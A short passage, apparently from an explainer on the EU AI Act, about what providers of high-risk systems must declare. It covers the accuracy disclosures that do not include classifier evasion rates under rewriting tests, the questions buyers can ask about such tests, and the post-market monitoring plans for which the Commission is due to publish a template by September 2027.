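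Once the rules apply, providers will have to declare a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to declare an evasion rate. Buyers who need one will have to ask for it, and ask which rewriting models, how many items and which version of the classifier the test used. Buyers of moderation systems outside the Act will have to ask for the same information.

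Providers must also keep monitoring high-risk systems after they go on sale. The law firm Steptoe reports that the amendment made the format of the monitoring plan more flexible but kept the obligation to have one. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template. A provider could state in the plan when it will repeat its rewriting tests.
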